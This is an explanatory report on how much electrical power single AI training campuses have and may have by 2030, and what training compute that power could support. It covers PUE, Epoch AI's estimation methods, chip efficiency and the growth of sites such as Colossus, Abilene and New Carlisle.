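# Power available to a single frontier training site by 2030

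## What a campus's power figure measures

AI companies train and run their models in data centers, buildings full of specialized computer chips. A campus is a group of these buildings, on one property or adjoining ones, that draws electricity as a single site. Electrical power has become the usual measure of a campus's size because the chips use so much of it and a large supply in one place is hard to get. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of these campuses, estimates that the computing hardware at the largest one needed a little over one gigawatt in November 2026.

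The power available at one campus matters for the future of AI because developers have usually trained each of their most capable ("frontier") models in one place. The computation used in those training runs grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Any forecast for 2030 has to start from published power figures, but two accurate figures for the same campus can differ by more than 40%.

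### Watts, watt-hours and one gigawatt

The watt is a unit of power, the rate at which something uses energy. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. A campus that drew 1 GW continuously for a year would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, so the city's average draw is about 1 GW. Comparing a 1 GW campus to Seattle slightly overstates the campus's energy use, because 1 GW is the campus's maximum draw and no campus sustains its maximum all year.

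A large training run spreads one calculation over many chips that must repeatedly exchange intermediate results, and putting the chips close together makes that exchange faster and simpler. Links between distant data centers also add points of failure, as Epoch AI notes, and a developer who builds on one site needs approval only there. But a company that can train across several sites can use spare power wherever it finds it, so the limit on one campus does not strictly limit a training run. Epoch AI's best guess was that single-site training would stay the norm for two years, though it called this far from clear. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry.

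### From the transmission line to the rack

Electricity reaches a campus over high-voltage transmission lines. At a substation on or beside the site, transformers lower the voltage, and smaller transformers lower it again closer to the computers. The campus at Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, has two substations. A 200 MW substation was enough for the first two buildings, and the campus added a 1 GW substation as it grew to eight, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). The campus also generates electricity from natural gas in its own turbines. The industry calls such supply "behind the meter" because it does not pass through the utility's meter.

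If the main supply fails, backup generators take over, most of them diesel. Plans for one data center serving Anthropic include 238 backup generators. Diesel is seldom used for more than backup in the United States, because sites that emit over 100 tons of pollutants a year face heavier federal permitting. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale diesel generation could exceed that threshold within a few hours.

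Inside the buildings, the power goes to racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. A standard Nvidia rack for AI holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Nearly all of that power becomes heat. A liquid coolant absorbs the heat from metal plates on the chips and transfers it to water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Chillers, which work like refrigerators, then expel the heat outdoors. Some chillers send it to a tower, where evaporating water removes it. Others blow air across their coils, which uses less water but more electricity.

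### Who supplies and regulates the power

A utility owns the local wires and usually sells the electricity. A developer who wants power for a campus applies to the utility, which studies the request and builds whatever new equipment the connection needs.

The grid operator runs a region's transmission system, often across many utilities. For example, PJM covers much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, and ERCOT covers most of Texas. A grid operator is commonly also the region's "balancing authority", which *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) defines as the single entity responsible for keeping generation and consumption in balance.

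Each state has a regulator, usually called a public utility commission, which approves what utilities charge and so decides who pays for a new connection. The Texas commission also approves the rules of the state's grid operator, ERCOT. In May 2025 it approved a formal procedure for connecting large loads, which are customers big enough to need their own transmission study (ERCOT, *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A*, 2025). In June 2026 it let ERCOT study these customers' connection requests in batches (Interconnection.fyi, *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More*, 2026).

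The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the interstate transmission of electricity, but it had always left the connection of retail customers to the states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. In June 2026, FERC ordered six grid operators, not including ERCOT, to defend or change their rules for large loads. The limits of its authority are still unsettled. In October, it rejected most of a PJM plan, partly for intruding on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). By mid-November, PJM and other operators had filed new proposals (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

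### Facility power, IT power and PUE

IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs: the AI chips, the rest of the servers and the network equipment between them. Facility power is the capacity of the whole campus, which adds cooling, lighting and the losses in electrical equipment. Their ratio is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that every watt reached the computers. *Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE)*, from The Green Grid, the industry consortium that promoted the metric, defines it in terms of energy, so published values are usually averages over a period such as a year. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an industry average of 1.52, or 1.36 when larger facilities count for more, and puts new large facilities at 1.3 or lower. Campus planners need the peak PUE,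 the ratio when everything runs at full load, because the electrical supply also has to cover hot afternoons, when cooling uses the most power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run very large data centers of their own, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence about a site.

If a campus's computers need 1.0 GW and its peak PUE is 1.3, the utility has to plan for 1.3 GW. The owner of the chips can correctly call it a 1.0 GW campus, and the utility can correctly call it a 1.3 GW campus. This ratio is typical, since the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database add up to 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power.

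Whether Abilene counts as a gigawatt campus depends on whether the figure is for IT power or facility power. Its IT power is 824 MW, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's American sites, lists the finished campus at 1.2 GW of facility power. When Epoch AI launched its database, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), it tracked facility power and expected Abilene to pass 1 GW in July 2026. It now ranks sites by IT power, and by that measure Abilene has not passed 1 GW and is not projected to.

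Companies do not report power consistently either. The developer Vantage's figure of 1.4 GW for its campus in nearby Shackelford County refers to IT power, while Epoch AI puts the facility power at about 2 GW. In the filing for its stock-market listing, SpaceX described the first cluster at its Colossus 2 site in Memphis as "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes this to mean the power of the servers alone, which comes to 239 MW of IT power when network and management equipment is included. A figure for the AI chips alone would be lower still, at roughly two fifths of facility power in a typical Nvidia-based design.

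### From ambition to average draw

Even when it is clear which quantity a headline figure refers to, the figure may describe anything from an ambition to measured power use. Ambitions are very easy to announce or abandon. For example, OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, then decided to put that capacity elsewhere.

A request to a utility is the next step, and it commits the developer to little. ERCOT sorts requests by how far they have come, and Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the totals for April 2026, which cover large loads of every kind:

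| Stage in ERCOT's process | GW |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 |
| Study requirements met | 22 |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Observed energized | 5.9 |
| All applications | 445.8 |

Little more than 1% of the power that customers had asked for was in use.

A signed contract is stronger evidence, since it normally binds the utility to deliver power and the customer to pay for it, though delivery may still depend on unbuilt lines and substations. Construction is stronger evidence still, and is visible from above, but companies can pause or shrink a project after work begins. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025. The developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight campus in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four.

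Energized capacity is the power a site can draw today. It usually grows building by building, and companies' terms for it can mean different things. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had "delivered" six of Abilene's eight buildings, or 618 MW, and Epoch AI assumes that the chips in them were installed and ready. In Shackelford County, a delivery date marks only the day Vantage hands a finished building to its tenant. A substation's capacity can also exceed what the site's buildings are ready to use. Abilene's 1 GW substation looked complete in July 2026, while four of the buildings were still being fitted out.

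Average draw is lower than energized capacity because chips sit idle at times and equipment needs maintenance. Epoch AI puts it at 60–80% of capacity, so a finished campus with 1.3 GW of facility power would average about 0.8–1.0 GW. Published descriptions often don't distinguish between draw and capacity. For example, Epoch AI's overview describes Colossus 2 as "drawing 1,246 MW", which is its IT capacity. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) defines its "observed energized" figure as the sum of the highest consumption ever recorded at each load, whenever each peak occurred.

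None of these figures shows who uses the power, or for what. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2 but shares them with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all the computing capacity at the older Colossus 1, also in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Developers use the same kinds of chips for training, for experiments and for serving finished models to customers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that a whole data center does not necessarily work on a single training run. A campus's capacity is best read as an upper limit on the power of any training run it could host.

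The boundary of a site is also partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or facility operator and, as a rule of thumb, are within 10 km of each other, even if no network connects them. Some of its entries may therefore be looser groupings than a campus. But its 824 MW figure for Abilene excludes the 900 MW that Microsoft and Crusoe plan on the adjacent land.

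### How Epoch AI estimates capacity

Since owners seldom publish full specifications, comparisons between campuses rely heavily on Epoch AI's estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, and recognize an AI data center by its outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and substation. Images taken over time show when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs. Permits provide some details that images can't, such as the capacity of each generator or the number of buildings still to come.

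The cooling equipment matters most, because a site has to remove roughly as much heat as its computers consume in electricity. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures features such as the number and diameter of their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, converts these into cooling capacity. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

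The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Where Epoch AI knows how many chips a site holds, it can use another route:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers network and other equipment outside the servers. Epoch AI trusts the chip count more, but rarely has one.

The method can be very accurate. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. For Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. But at Fairwater in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and got 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

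Epoch AI says about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 1.0 GW, that range is about 0.7 to 1.4 GW, so adjacent sites in a ranking could be in the wrong order. Epoch AI also had fairly little data for checking its cooling model, with the true cooling capacity known in only two cases. In the other cases, the model's estimates were 77–118% of a reference value, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same reference values.

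The other weakness is the coverage of Epoch AI's database, which Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 at 45% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Most of the sites are in the United States, and countries vary a good deal in how they publish permits. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling equipment for the model to measure. These gaps probably matter less for the very largest campuses, which are hard to hide, than for the many sites below 100 MW. The more serious limit for 2030 is that Epoch AI chooses to list a planned site only after construction has started, so its coverage of future sites mostly ends two or three years out.

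## From gigawatts to training FLOP

Developers measure the size of a training run by counting its floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that can have fractional parts. Researchers write these large totals in the form 2e25, which means 2 followed by 25 zeros. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took around 2e25 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. xAI's Grok 3 took roughly 4e26 FLOP two years later, according to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). EPRI, a non-profit energy research institute, contracted Epoch AI to prepare that paper.

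The largest run that a campus could host follows from its power in a few steps:

training FLOP = facility power ÷ PUE ÷ IT power per chip × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds × share of the site given to the run

The two divisions give the number of chips the site can power. Multiplying by peak speed and utilization gives their actual computing rate, and the last two factors convert that rate into the total FLOP for one run.

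### How many chips a gigawatt can power

A 1 GW campus with a peak PUE of 1.2 has 833 MW for its computing hardware. The Nvidia H100, the chip behind the largest models of early 2025, is rated at 700 W. But a server with eight H100s uses up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip, because it also contains ordinary processors, cooling and networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents its database of chip clusters, uses the same ratio, about 1.82 times the chip's rating. The network between servers adds more, and in 2024 Epoch AI put the full multiple at 1.96. That comes to 1,370 W, so 1.4 kW of IT power per H100 is a reasonable round figure. For Nvidia's later GB200 systems, Epoch AI uses a lower multiple of 1.74.

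At 1.4 kW each, 833 MW supports about 595,000 H100s. This estimate may be slightly pessimistic, because the first 100,000 H100s at xAI's Colossus had a peak capacity of 150 MW, or 1,500 W per chip including cooling, while the figures above imply 1,680 W.

### How much those chips compute

An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 1e15 FLOP/s. Nvidia often advertises a "sparse" figure twice as high, which counts operations the chip can skip because some of the numbers are zero. Frontier training runs generally don't skip these operations, so the lower, "dense" figure is the right one to use.

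No training run sustains its chips' peak speed, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilization, the share of peak speed that a run achieves, is typically 30–40% according to EPRI, which found no clear trend over time. Better software raises utilization, but larger clusters lower it by adding communication delays. A chip running at 35% of its peak speed can still use most of its rated power, so a site with low utilization does not necessarily use little electricity.

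The remaining inputs are simple to state, though hard to predict. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, and any hours lost to outages or to curtailment by the grid operator come straight off that total. Suppose also that the run has the whole site to itself. Then:

- 1,000 MW ÷ 1.2 = 833 MW of IT power
- 833 MW ÷ 1.4 kW = 595,000 chips
- 595,000 × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.35 = 2.1e20 FLOP/s
- 2.1e20 FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds = 1.8e27 FLOP

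A gigawatt of H100s could support a training run about 90 times the size of GPT-4's, or four to five times the size of Grok 3's.

The formula gives roughly the right training compute for Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose training hardware is public. Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s. At 35% utilization, the formula gives 3.5e25 FLOP if the run lasted 72 days, as Epoch AI reports, or 4.4e25 if it lasted 90 days, as EPRI reports. Both results are within about 15% of Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8e25, an error much smaller than the uncertainty about what developers will do in 2030.

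### The same gigawatt with 2026 chips

Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, was in full production in 2026. Nvidia lists 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW per chip, but doesn't specify whether the 100 MW is IT power or facility power. The cautious assumption is IT power, which means a 1 GW campus with a PUE of 1.2 holds about 333,000 Rubin chips. If it is facility power, all the Rubin totals below should be 20% higher.

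The specification gives a different dense peak for each number format:

| Number format | Peak FLOP/s per Rubin chip | 1 GW for 100 days at 35% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4e15 | 4.0e27 FLOP |
| 8-bit | 1.75e16 | 1.8e28 FLOP |
| 4-bit (Nvidia's NVFP4) | 3.5e16 | 3.5e28 FLOP |

The choice of number format matters far more for Rubin than for the H100. Rubin does 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, while the H100 does it only twice as fast. Most of Nvidia's recent improvement has been in the shorter formats. Rubin does about five times as many 8-bit operations per watt as the H100, but only 2.2 times as many 16-bit operations.

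The 8-bit row is the most relevant for training. Epoch AI says in the documentation for its data center database that, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Developers may also mix formats. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 partly in 8-bit and partly in 16-bit. A mixed run of this kind on Rubin would fall between the first two rows.

The 35% utilization might also not hold at the higher speed. EPRI warns that a switch to 8-bit might not deliver its full theoretical gain, because utilization could fall or training quality could suffer. Nvidia is more optimistic, projecting that Rubin could train a ten-trillion-parameter model in one month with a quarter as many chips as its GB200 system. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, puts the increase in peak 8-bit speed at about 3.5 times, so Nvidia evidently expects no loss of utilization between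 these generations. But this is a manufacturer's projection relative to GB200, not a measurement of Rubin's utilization.

FLOP totals are also hard to compare because an 8-bit multiplication counts as one FLOP, the same as a more precise 16-bit one. Some of the apparent growth in training compute between GPT-4 and a 2030 run will therefore come from less precise arithmetic.

### What real campuses get from a megawatt

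Epoch AI states each site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit speed. The capacity per megawatt depends on the type of chip. At 1.4 kW per chip, a site full of H100s would have about 710 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power.

In mid-2025, Nvidia's chips and Amazon's own Trainium chips provided about the same computing power per megawatt of facility power. Colossus 1, which uses Nvidia chips, had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in May and a peak capacity of 300 MW. The Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses Trainium chips and serves Anthropic, had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June, and its first phase was to use 450 MW. Both work out at roughly 670 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

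The comparison below shows the gap that had opened by November 2026. It combines Epoch AI's power estimates for that month with the latest computing capacity it projected for each site by then.

| Campus | Chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 820,000 | 790 |
| Abilene | Nvidia Blackwell | 824 MW | 1.0 million | 1,210 |

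New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but less computing capacity. For a 100-day run with 8-bit arithmetic, 35% utilization and a PUE of 1.2, the formula gives about 3.9e27 FLOP per gigawatt of facility power with New Carlisle's chips and 6.0e27 with Abilene's, a lead of about 50% for Abilene. But cooling raises Abilene's actual peak PUE above 1.4, which reduces that lead to about 25%.

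The Abilene figure fits what is known about the hardware. EPRI puts the efficiency gain from the H100 to Blackwell's B200 at 62%, which would imply about 1,160 H100-equivalents per megawatt. This agreement is not fully independent, because at most sites Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from the power, so the ratio of the two mainly reflects its own assumption about the chips. Colossus 1 is a better test because its owner disclosed its chip count, and Abilene's developer also published one. For New Carlisle and Abilene, the computing and power estimates could also be somewhat mismatched, since the computing projections date from around June 2026 and the power estimates from November.

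### Carrying the result to 2030

Chips will be more efficient by 2030, so the same gigawatt will support a larger training run. EPRI uses two rates of improvement. The lower rate, 33% a year, is the average of two historical trends: 26% a year across 47 chips from 2010 to 2023, and 40% a year across nine of the most widely used AI chips since 2019. The higher rate, 52% a year, also includes a doubling of efficiency from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training. Spread over five years, that doubling adds about 15% a year, and 1.33 × 1.15 is roughly 1.52.

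The projection must start from a 16-bit speed because the higher growth rate, 52% a year, already includes the gain from 8-bit arithmetic. Applying that rate to the H100's 8-bit speed would count the doubling from 8-bit arithmetic twice. Starting from 1.8e27 FLOP per gigawatt in 2025, five years of growth multiplies the result by 4.2 at the lower rate and by 8.1 at the higher one. The table keeps the other assumptions: a PUE of 1.2, 35% utilization, and a 100-day run using the whole site.

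| Facility power | 2030, at 33% a year | 2030, at 52% a year, including 8-bit | Rubin as specified in 2026, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 7.5e27 | 1.5e28 | 1.8e28 |
| 2.5 GW | 1.9e28 | 3.7e28 | 4.4e28 |
| 5 GW | 3.7e28 | 7.3e28 | 8.8e28 |
| 10 GW | 7.5e28 | 1.5e29 | 1.8e29 |

The last column involves no growth, yet it is already higher than the 2030 projections. One reason is that the projections start from the H100, which the largest models of early 2025 had trained on, although Nvidia had begun delivering the more efficient B200 in late 2024. The larger reason is that EPRI assumed 8-bit training would double efficiency, as it does on the H100, but on Rubin 8-bit training more than quadruples efficiency.

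The 33% column now looks too low for a frontier run, unless developers go back to 16-bit training. The 52% column is a cautious estimate. If 8-bit efficiency improved by 33% a year from Rubin's level in 2026, a campus with only 2030 chips would reach 5.5e28 FLOP per gigawatt in 100 days, three times the figure in the last column. But few campuses will have only 2030 chips, because a multi-gigawatt site takes years to fill. The Rubin column is probably a fair middle estimate for a campus that reaches full size in 2030.

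### Epoch AI's range of 1e28 to 3e29

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that campuses of 1 to 5 GW were likely possible by 2030 and would support training runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. The upper figure is about four times the value for a 5 GW campus in the table's 52% column. Nearly all of the difference comes from the length of the run.

The hardware assumptions are almost the same. Epoch AI started from the H100 at 1,700 W of facility power, expected efficiency to improve fourfold by 2030, and added a doubling for 8-bit training. Together these give an eightfold gain, compared with 8.1 in the table. Epoch AI estimated in its notes that a 5 GW campus would perform about 7e28 FLOP in 100 days, which matches the table's 7.3e28 and implies utilization of about 35%. Epoch AI produced both sets of assumptions, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent sources would be.

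Epoch AI allowed for training runs of two to nine months. At the bottom of its range, 1 GW would reach 1e28 FLOP in about 70 days. Towards the top, it described a 5 GW campus that reaches 2e29 FLOP by training for more than 300 days, slightly beyond its own nine-month limit. The same campus would reach 3e29 FLOP with utilization of about 50% over 300 days, or with a 14-month run at 35%.

Epoch AI also worked backward, estimating how much power a 2e29 FLOP run would need. Such a run would use about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B's. Four times better efficiency, a doubling of output from 8-bit arithmetic, and a run three times as long would together reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's 27 MW, or a little under 6 GW. The formula gives nearly the same total compute for 6 GW over 216 days, three times the length of Llama's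 run.

A 5 GW campus using Rubin chips in 8-bit would reach 3e29 FLOP, the top of the range, in about 340 days. With chips that had improved by 33% a year until 2030, it would take about 110 days. Reaching 3e29 FLOP therefore no longer requires an exceptionally long run, but it still requires a 5 GW campus devoted to one model and equipped with recent chips that perform as Nvidia specifies.

### Which inputs matter most

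Taking the 1 GW Rubin campus as the base, with 1.8e28 FLOP in 100 days of 8-bit training, these changes would alter the total as follows:

| Input | Change | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16-bit or 4-bit | 0.23 or 2.0 |
| Run length | 60 or 270 days | 0.6 or 2.7 |
| Share of the site | half | 0.5 |
| Older chips | half the IT power goes to Blackwell | 0.67 |
| Utilization | 30% or 40% | 0.86 or 1.14 |
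| Peak PUE | 1.4 or 1.1 | 0.86 or 1.09 |

Utilization and PUE attract a lot of engineering effort, but within their usual ranges they barely register next to the others.

The main uncertainty about number format is whether 4-bit training will become normal. In 2024 Epoch AI assumed it would not, because researchers had demonstrated it only in particular settings. Nvidia now publishes a 4-bit training speed for Rubin, which makes the doubling available on paper. That speed is evidence of what the chip can do, but only weak evidence about how good a frontier model trained this way would be.

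Training runs have been getting longer. GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days and Grok 3 perhaps 120, and the longest disclosed run among recent large models, for Falcon-180B, took 180. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that run lengths grow about 1.4 times a year, which would bring frontier runs to a year around 2029, with a 90% confidence interval of 2026 to 2036. They will probably stop short of that, because developers want to release models more than once a year, and because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a run longer than 14 or 15 months would produce a worse model than one that started later and finished on the same day. EPRI expects growth to slow to 10–20% a year. At 15% a year, runs would last about 200 days in 2030, which would double every figure in the 2030 table.

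The share of the site used for training could easily cancel that gain. A company also has to serve customers and run experiments, and it may not want to move all of that work elsewhere for six months. Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that up to 80% of a company's capacity might go to training at the start of a large run. It reasoned that if computation for training grows fourfold a year, and serving last year's models takes as much computation as training them did, then serving takes only a quarter of this year's total. OpenAI's projected spending for 2024 was more evenly split, with $3 billion for training, $2 billion for serving models and $1 billion for research. Amazon may use New Carlisle for smaller models or for serving customers if a single enormous run proves unnecessary.

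Older chips reduce a site's total computing capacity, which headline power figures don't show. A campus that opens in phases will contain two or three generations of chips, and owners are slow to discard hardware that cost billions. By specification, Rubin chips have nearly three times the 8-bit speed per megawatt of the Blackwell chips at Abilene. If half of a campus's power still goes to Blackwell chips, the campus has about two thirds of the capacity of an all-Rubin one. With efficiency growing 33% a year, a campus whose chips are two years old on average has a little over half the capacity of a new one with the same power. A developer could leave the old chips out of a training run, but the run would then use a smaller share of the site.

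These adjustments multiply. A 200-day run on half of a campus yields the same total FLOP as a 100-day run on all of it. If older chips also draw half the IT power, and the run's share is split equally between Rubin and older chips, the 5 GW Rubin figure falls from 8.8e28 to 5.9e28 FLOP.

### What reinforcement learning changes

The utilization of 30–40% is typical of large training runs, which have mostly consisted of pretraining, where a model learns from a huge stock of existing text. All the text is available from the start, so the chips can process it in very large batches. Developers now follow pretraining with a growing amount of reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, an automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Utilization falls while the model is producing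 these attempts, which it has to do before it can learn from them.

A model writes its answers one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each new token the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, and a single answer gives them very little arithmetic to do with each parameter. They work efficiently only if they advance many answers at once. Epoch AI gives a formula for the smallest batch that keeps a chip's arithmetic fully occupied:

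minimum batch = peak FLOP/s × bytes per parameter ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

An H100 using 8-bit arithmetic must advance about 330 answers at once to reach its peak speed. Rubin needs about 460, based on the peak speed and bandwidth in Nvidia's specification, because arithmetic speed has improved faster than memory bandwidth. A Rubin system advancing only 46 answers at a time could use no more than about a tenth of its peak. Long tasks reduce utilization further, since some attempts finish early and leave the chips with fewer answers to work on.

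Suppose, for illustration, that utilization is 10% while the model writes and 35% while it learns. Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter, and writing one takes about two. If the model learns once from every token it writes, the average over the whole process is:

8 ÷ (2 ÷ 0.10 + 6 ÷ 0.35) = 21.5%

In reinforcement learning, writing the attempts accounts for a quarter of the operations but more than half of the time. A 1 GW Rubin campus that spent all 100 days on reinforcement learning would perform 1.1e28 FLOP, compared with 1.8e28 if it spent them all on pretraining. Splitting the time equally would give 1.4e28. Discarding unsuccessful attempts would lower the total further, because more of the time would go to writing, while larger batches would raise it.

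Reinforcement learning probably reduces total training FLOP by less than a factor of two, unless utilization while the model writes its attempts is well below 10%. It could matter more for where the work happens. Many copies of a model can attempt different tasks without exchanging results at every step, so a developer could do much of the writing on older chips or at another campus. EPRI notes that this kind of training may use different infrastructure from a pretraining cluster, which could make it easier to spread across sites. The power available at any one campus therefore limits a run's size less when reinforcement learning makes up more of the run.

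## How fast the largest campuses gained power, 2024–2026

Colossus 1 in Memphis had 139 MW of IT power in September 2024, when it became the largest AI data center by computing capacity. New Carlisle passed 1 GW in October 2026. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first with about 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Abilene with 824 MW. Colossus 2 had been first until mid-October, and it returned to first place soon after the November 6 ranking, when Epoch AI raised its estimate for the site to 1,246 MW.

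The table gives the history of seven large campuses. Most dates are inferred from satellite images. Epoch AI dates groundbreaking to the first visible land clearing or construction. It generally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. It expects about 80% of its operating dates for record-setting sites to fall within three months of the true date.

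| Campus | Groundbreaking | IT power after each step (MW) | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Apr 2024 | 35 (Aug 2024), 139 (Sep 2024), 278 (Feb 2025), 340 (Jul 2025) | Grid and on-site gas |
| Colossus 2 | Feb 2025 | 239 (Oct 2025), 490 (Apr 2026), 946 (Jun 2026) | Gas turbines and batteries, grid link from Nov 2026 |
| New Carlisle | Feb 2024 | 398 (Jun 2025), 626 (Dec 2025), 910 (Mar 2026), 1,037 (Oct 2026) | Probably grid |
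| Abilene | May 2024 | 103 (Sep 2025), 206 (Dec 2025), 412 (May 2026), 618 (Sep 2026), 824 (Nov 2026) | Grid and on-site gas |
| Prometheus | Apr 2022 | 76 (Oct 2025), 368 (Jan 2026), 471 (Aug 2026), 676 (expected Nov 2026) | Probably grid at first, then on-site gas |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Apr 2023 | 321 (Oct 2025), 636 (Jun 2026) | Grid |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Jul 2023 | 369 (Apr 2026) | Probably grid |

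### Colossus 1 and 2

xAI, now SpaceXAI, started work on Colossus 1 in April 2024 in a former Electrolux building. Because the shell already existed, the first chips were running in less than four months. Grid equipment arrived more slowly. Epoch AI saw a second substation close to being connected in March 2025, and a third one with its cables in place only in February 2026. Gas turbines supplied some of the power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of both sites, lists about 198 MW of on-site generation at Colossus 1 and 300 MW of grid power.

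A site's capacity can also fall. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1's capacity fell from 340 MW to 268 MW for several weeks in autumn 2025, while xAI was replacing chillers with cooling towers and finishing the third substation.

The company powered Colossus 2 with gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. It began clearing land next to another existing building in February 2025 and had 239 MW running in October. The turbines were just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, with batteries beside the data center. Epoch AI suggests the company may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval. The company then added more turbines and cooling equipment, and the site reached 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June.

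The June figure is based mainly on chip and power numbers in SpaceX's stock-market filing. Two checks gave slightly lower figures, with enough cooling equipment for about 850 MW of IT power and enough turbines for about 900 MW.

The turbines soon led to legal disputes. According to Zachary Skidmore of DataCenter Dynamics, a trade publication, environmental and civil rights groups gave notice in February 2026 that they intended to sue over 27 turbines they said had no permits. The company then obtained a Mississippi air permit for 41 turbines totaling 1.2 GW. Campaigners appealed the permit and filed a federal lawsuit alleging Clean Air Act violations. In July, the company reportedly agreed to remove 69 turbines over the following year, before a permanent 1.2 GW plant takes over. State regulators upheld the permit in November. Its 41 turbines will probably make up the permanent plant.

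The disputes don't seem to have slowed the campus much, since its capacity roughly quadrupled between February and June. They could still affect how long it can keep all of its generation.

SpaceXAI was meanwhile arranging a grid connection with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federally owned power company. On August 20, TVA's board approved a SpaceXAI affiliate's request for more than 100 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). SpaceXAI was to build the transmission lines and transformers. Until then, Memphis's city utility had supplied less than 160 MW to the company's two campuses in the county. Cleanview lists 300 MW of grid power for Colossus 1 alone, but that may be a contracted amount.

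On November 29, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, posted that the company was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA at 500 kilovolts, a voltage used for long-distance transmission. He said the link would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". TVA then announced that Colossus 2 was connected, but Skidmore reported that it did not confirm Musk's figure or how much power was immediately available. The board's "more than 100 MW" is a minimum, so it is compatible with Musk's claim but is weak evidence for it.

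The new supply could replace the temporary turbines or allow the campus to grow. Skidmore expects it to support two more buildings. But the campus may already need some of it. With 1,246 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the campus would need 1.5 to 1.7 GW at full load, more than the roughly 1.3 GW of on-site capacity that Cleanview counted. SpaceXAI would have to add generation or rely on TVA for the difference.

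Whatever the link provides, on-site gas let the campus start 13 months before TVA connected it.

### Prometheus

Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, also uses on-site gas, but its computers were ready before its power plants. *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, by measuredai, places the campus in the service area of the utility AEP Ohio. Six conventional buildings, which probably run on grid power, gave the campus 368 MW by January 2026.

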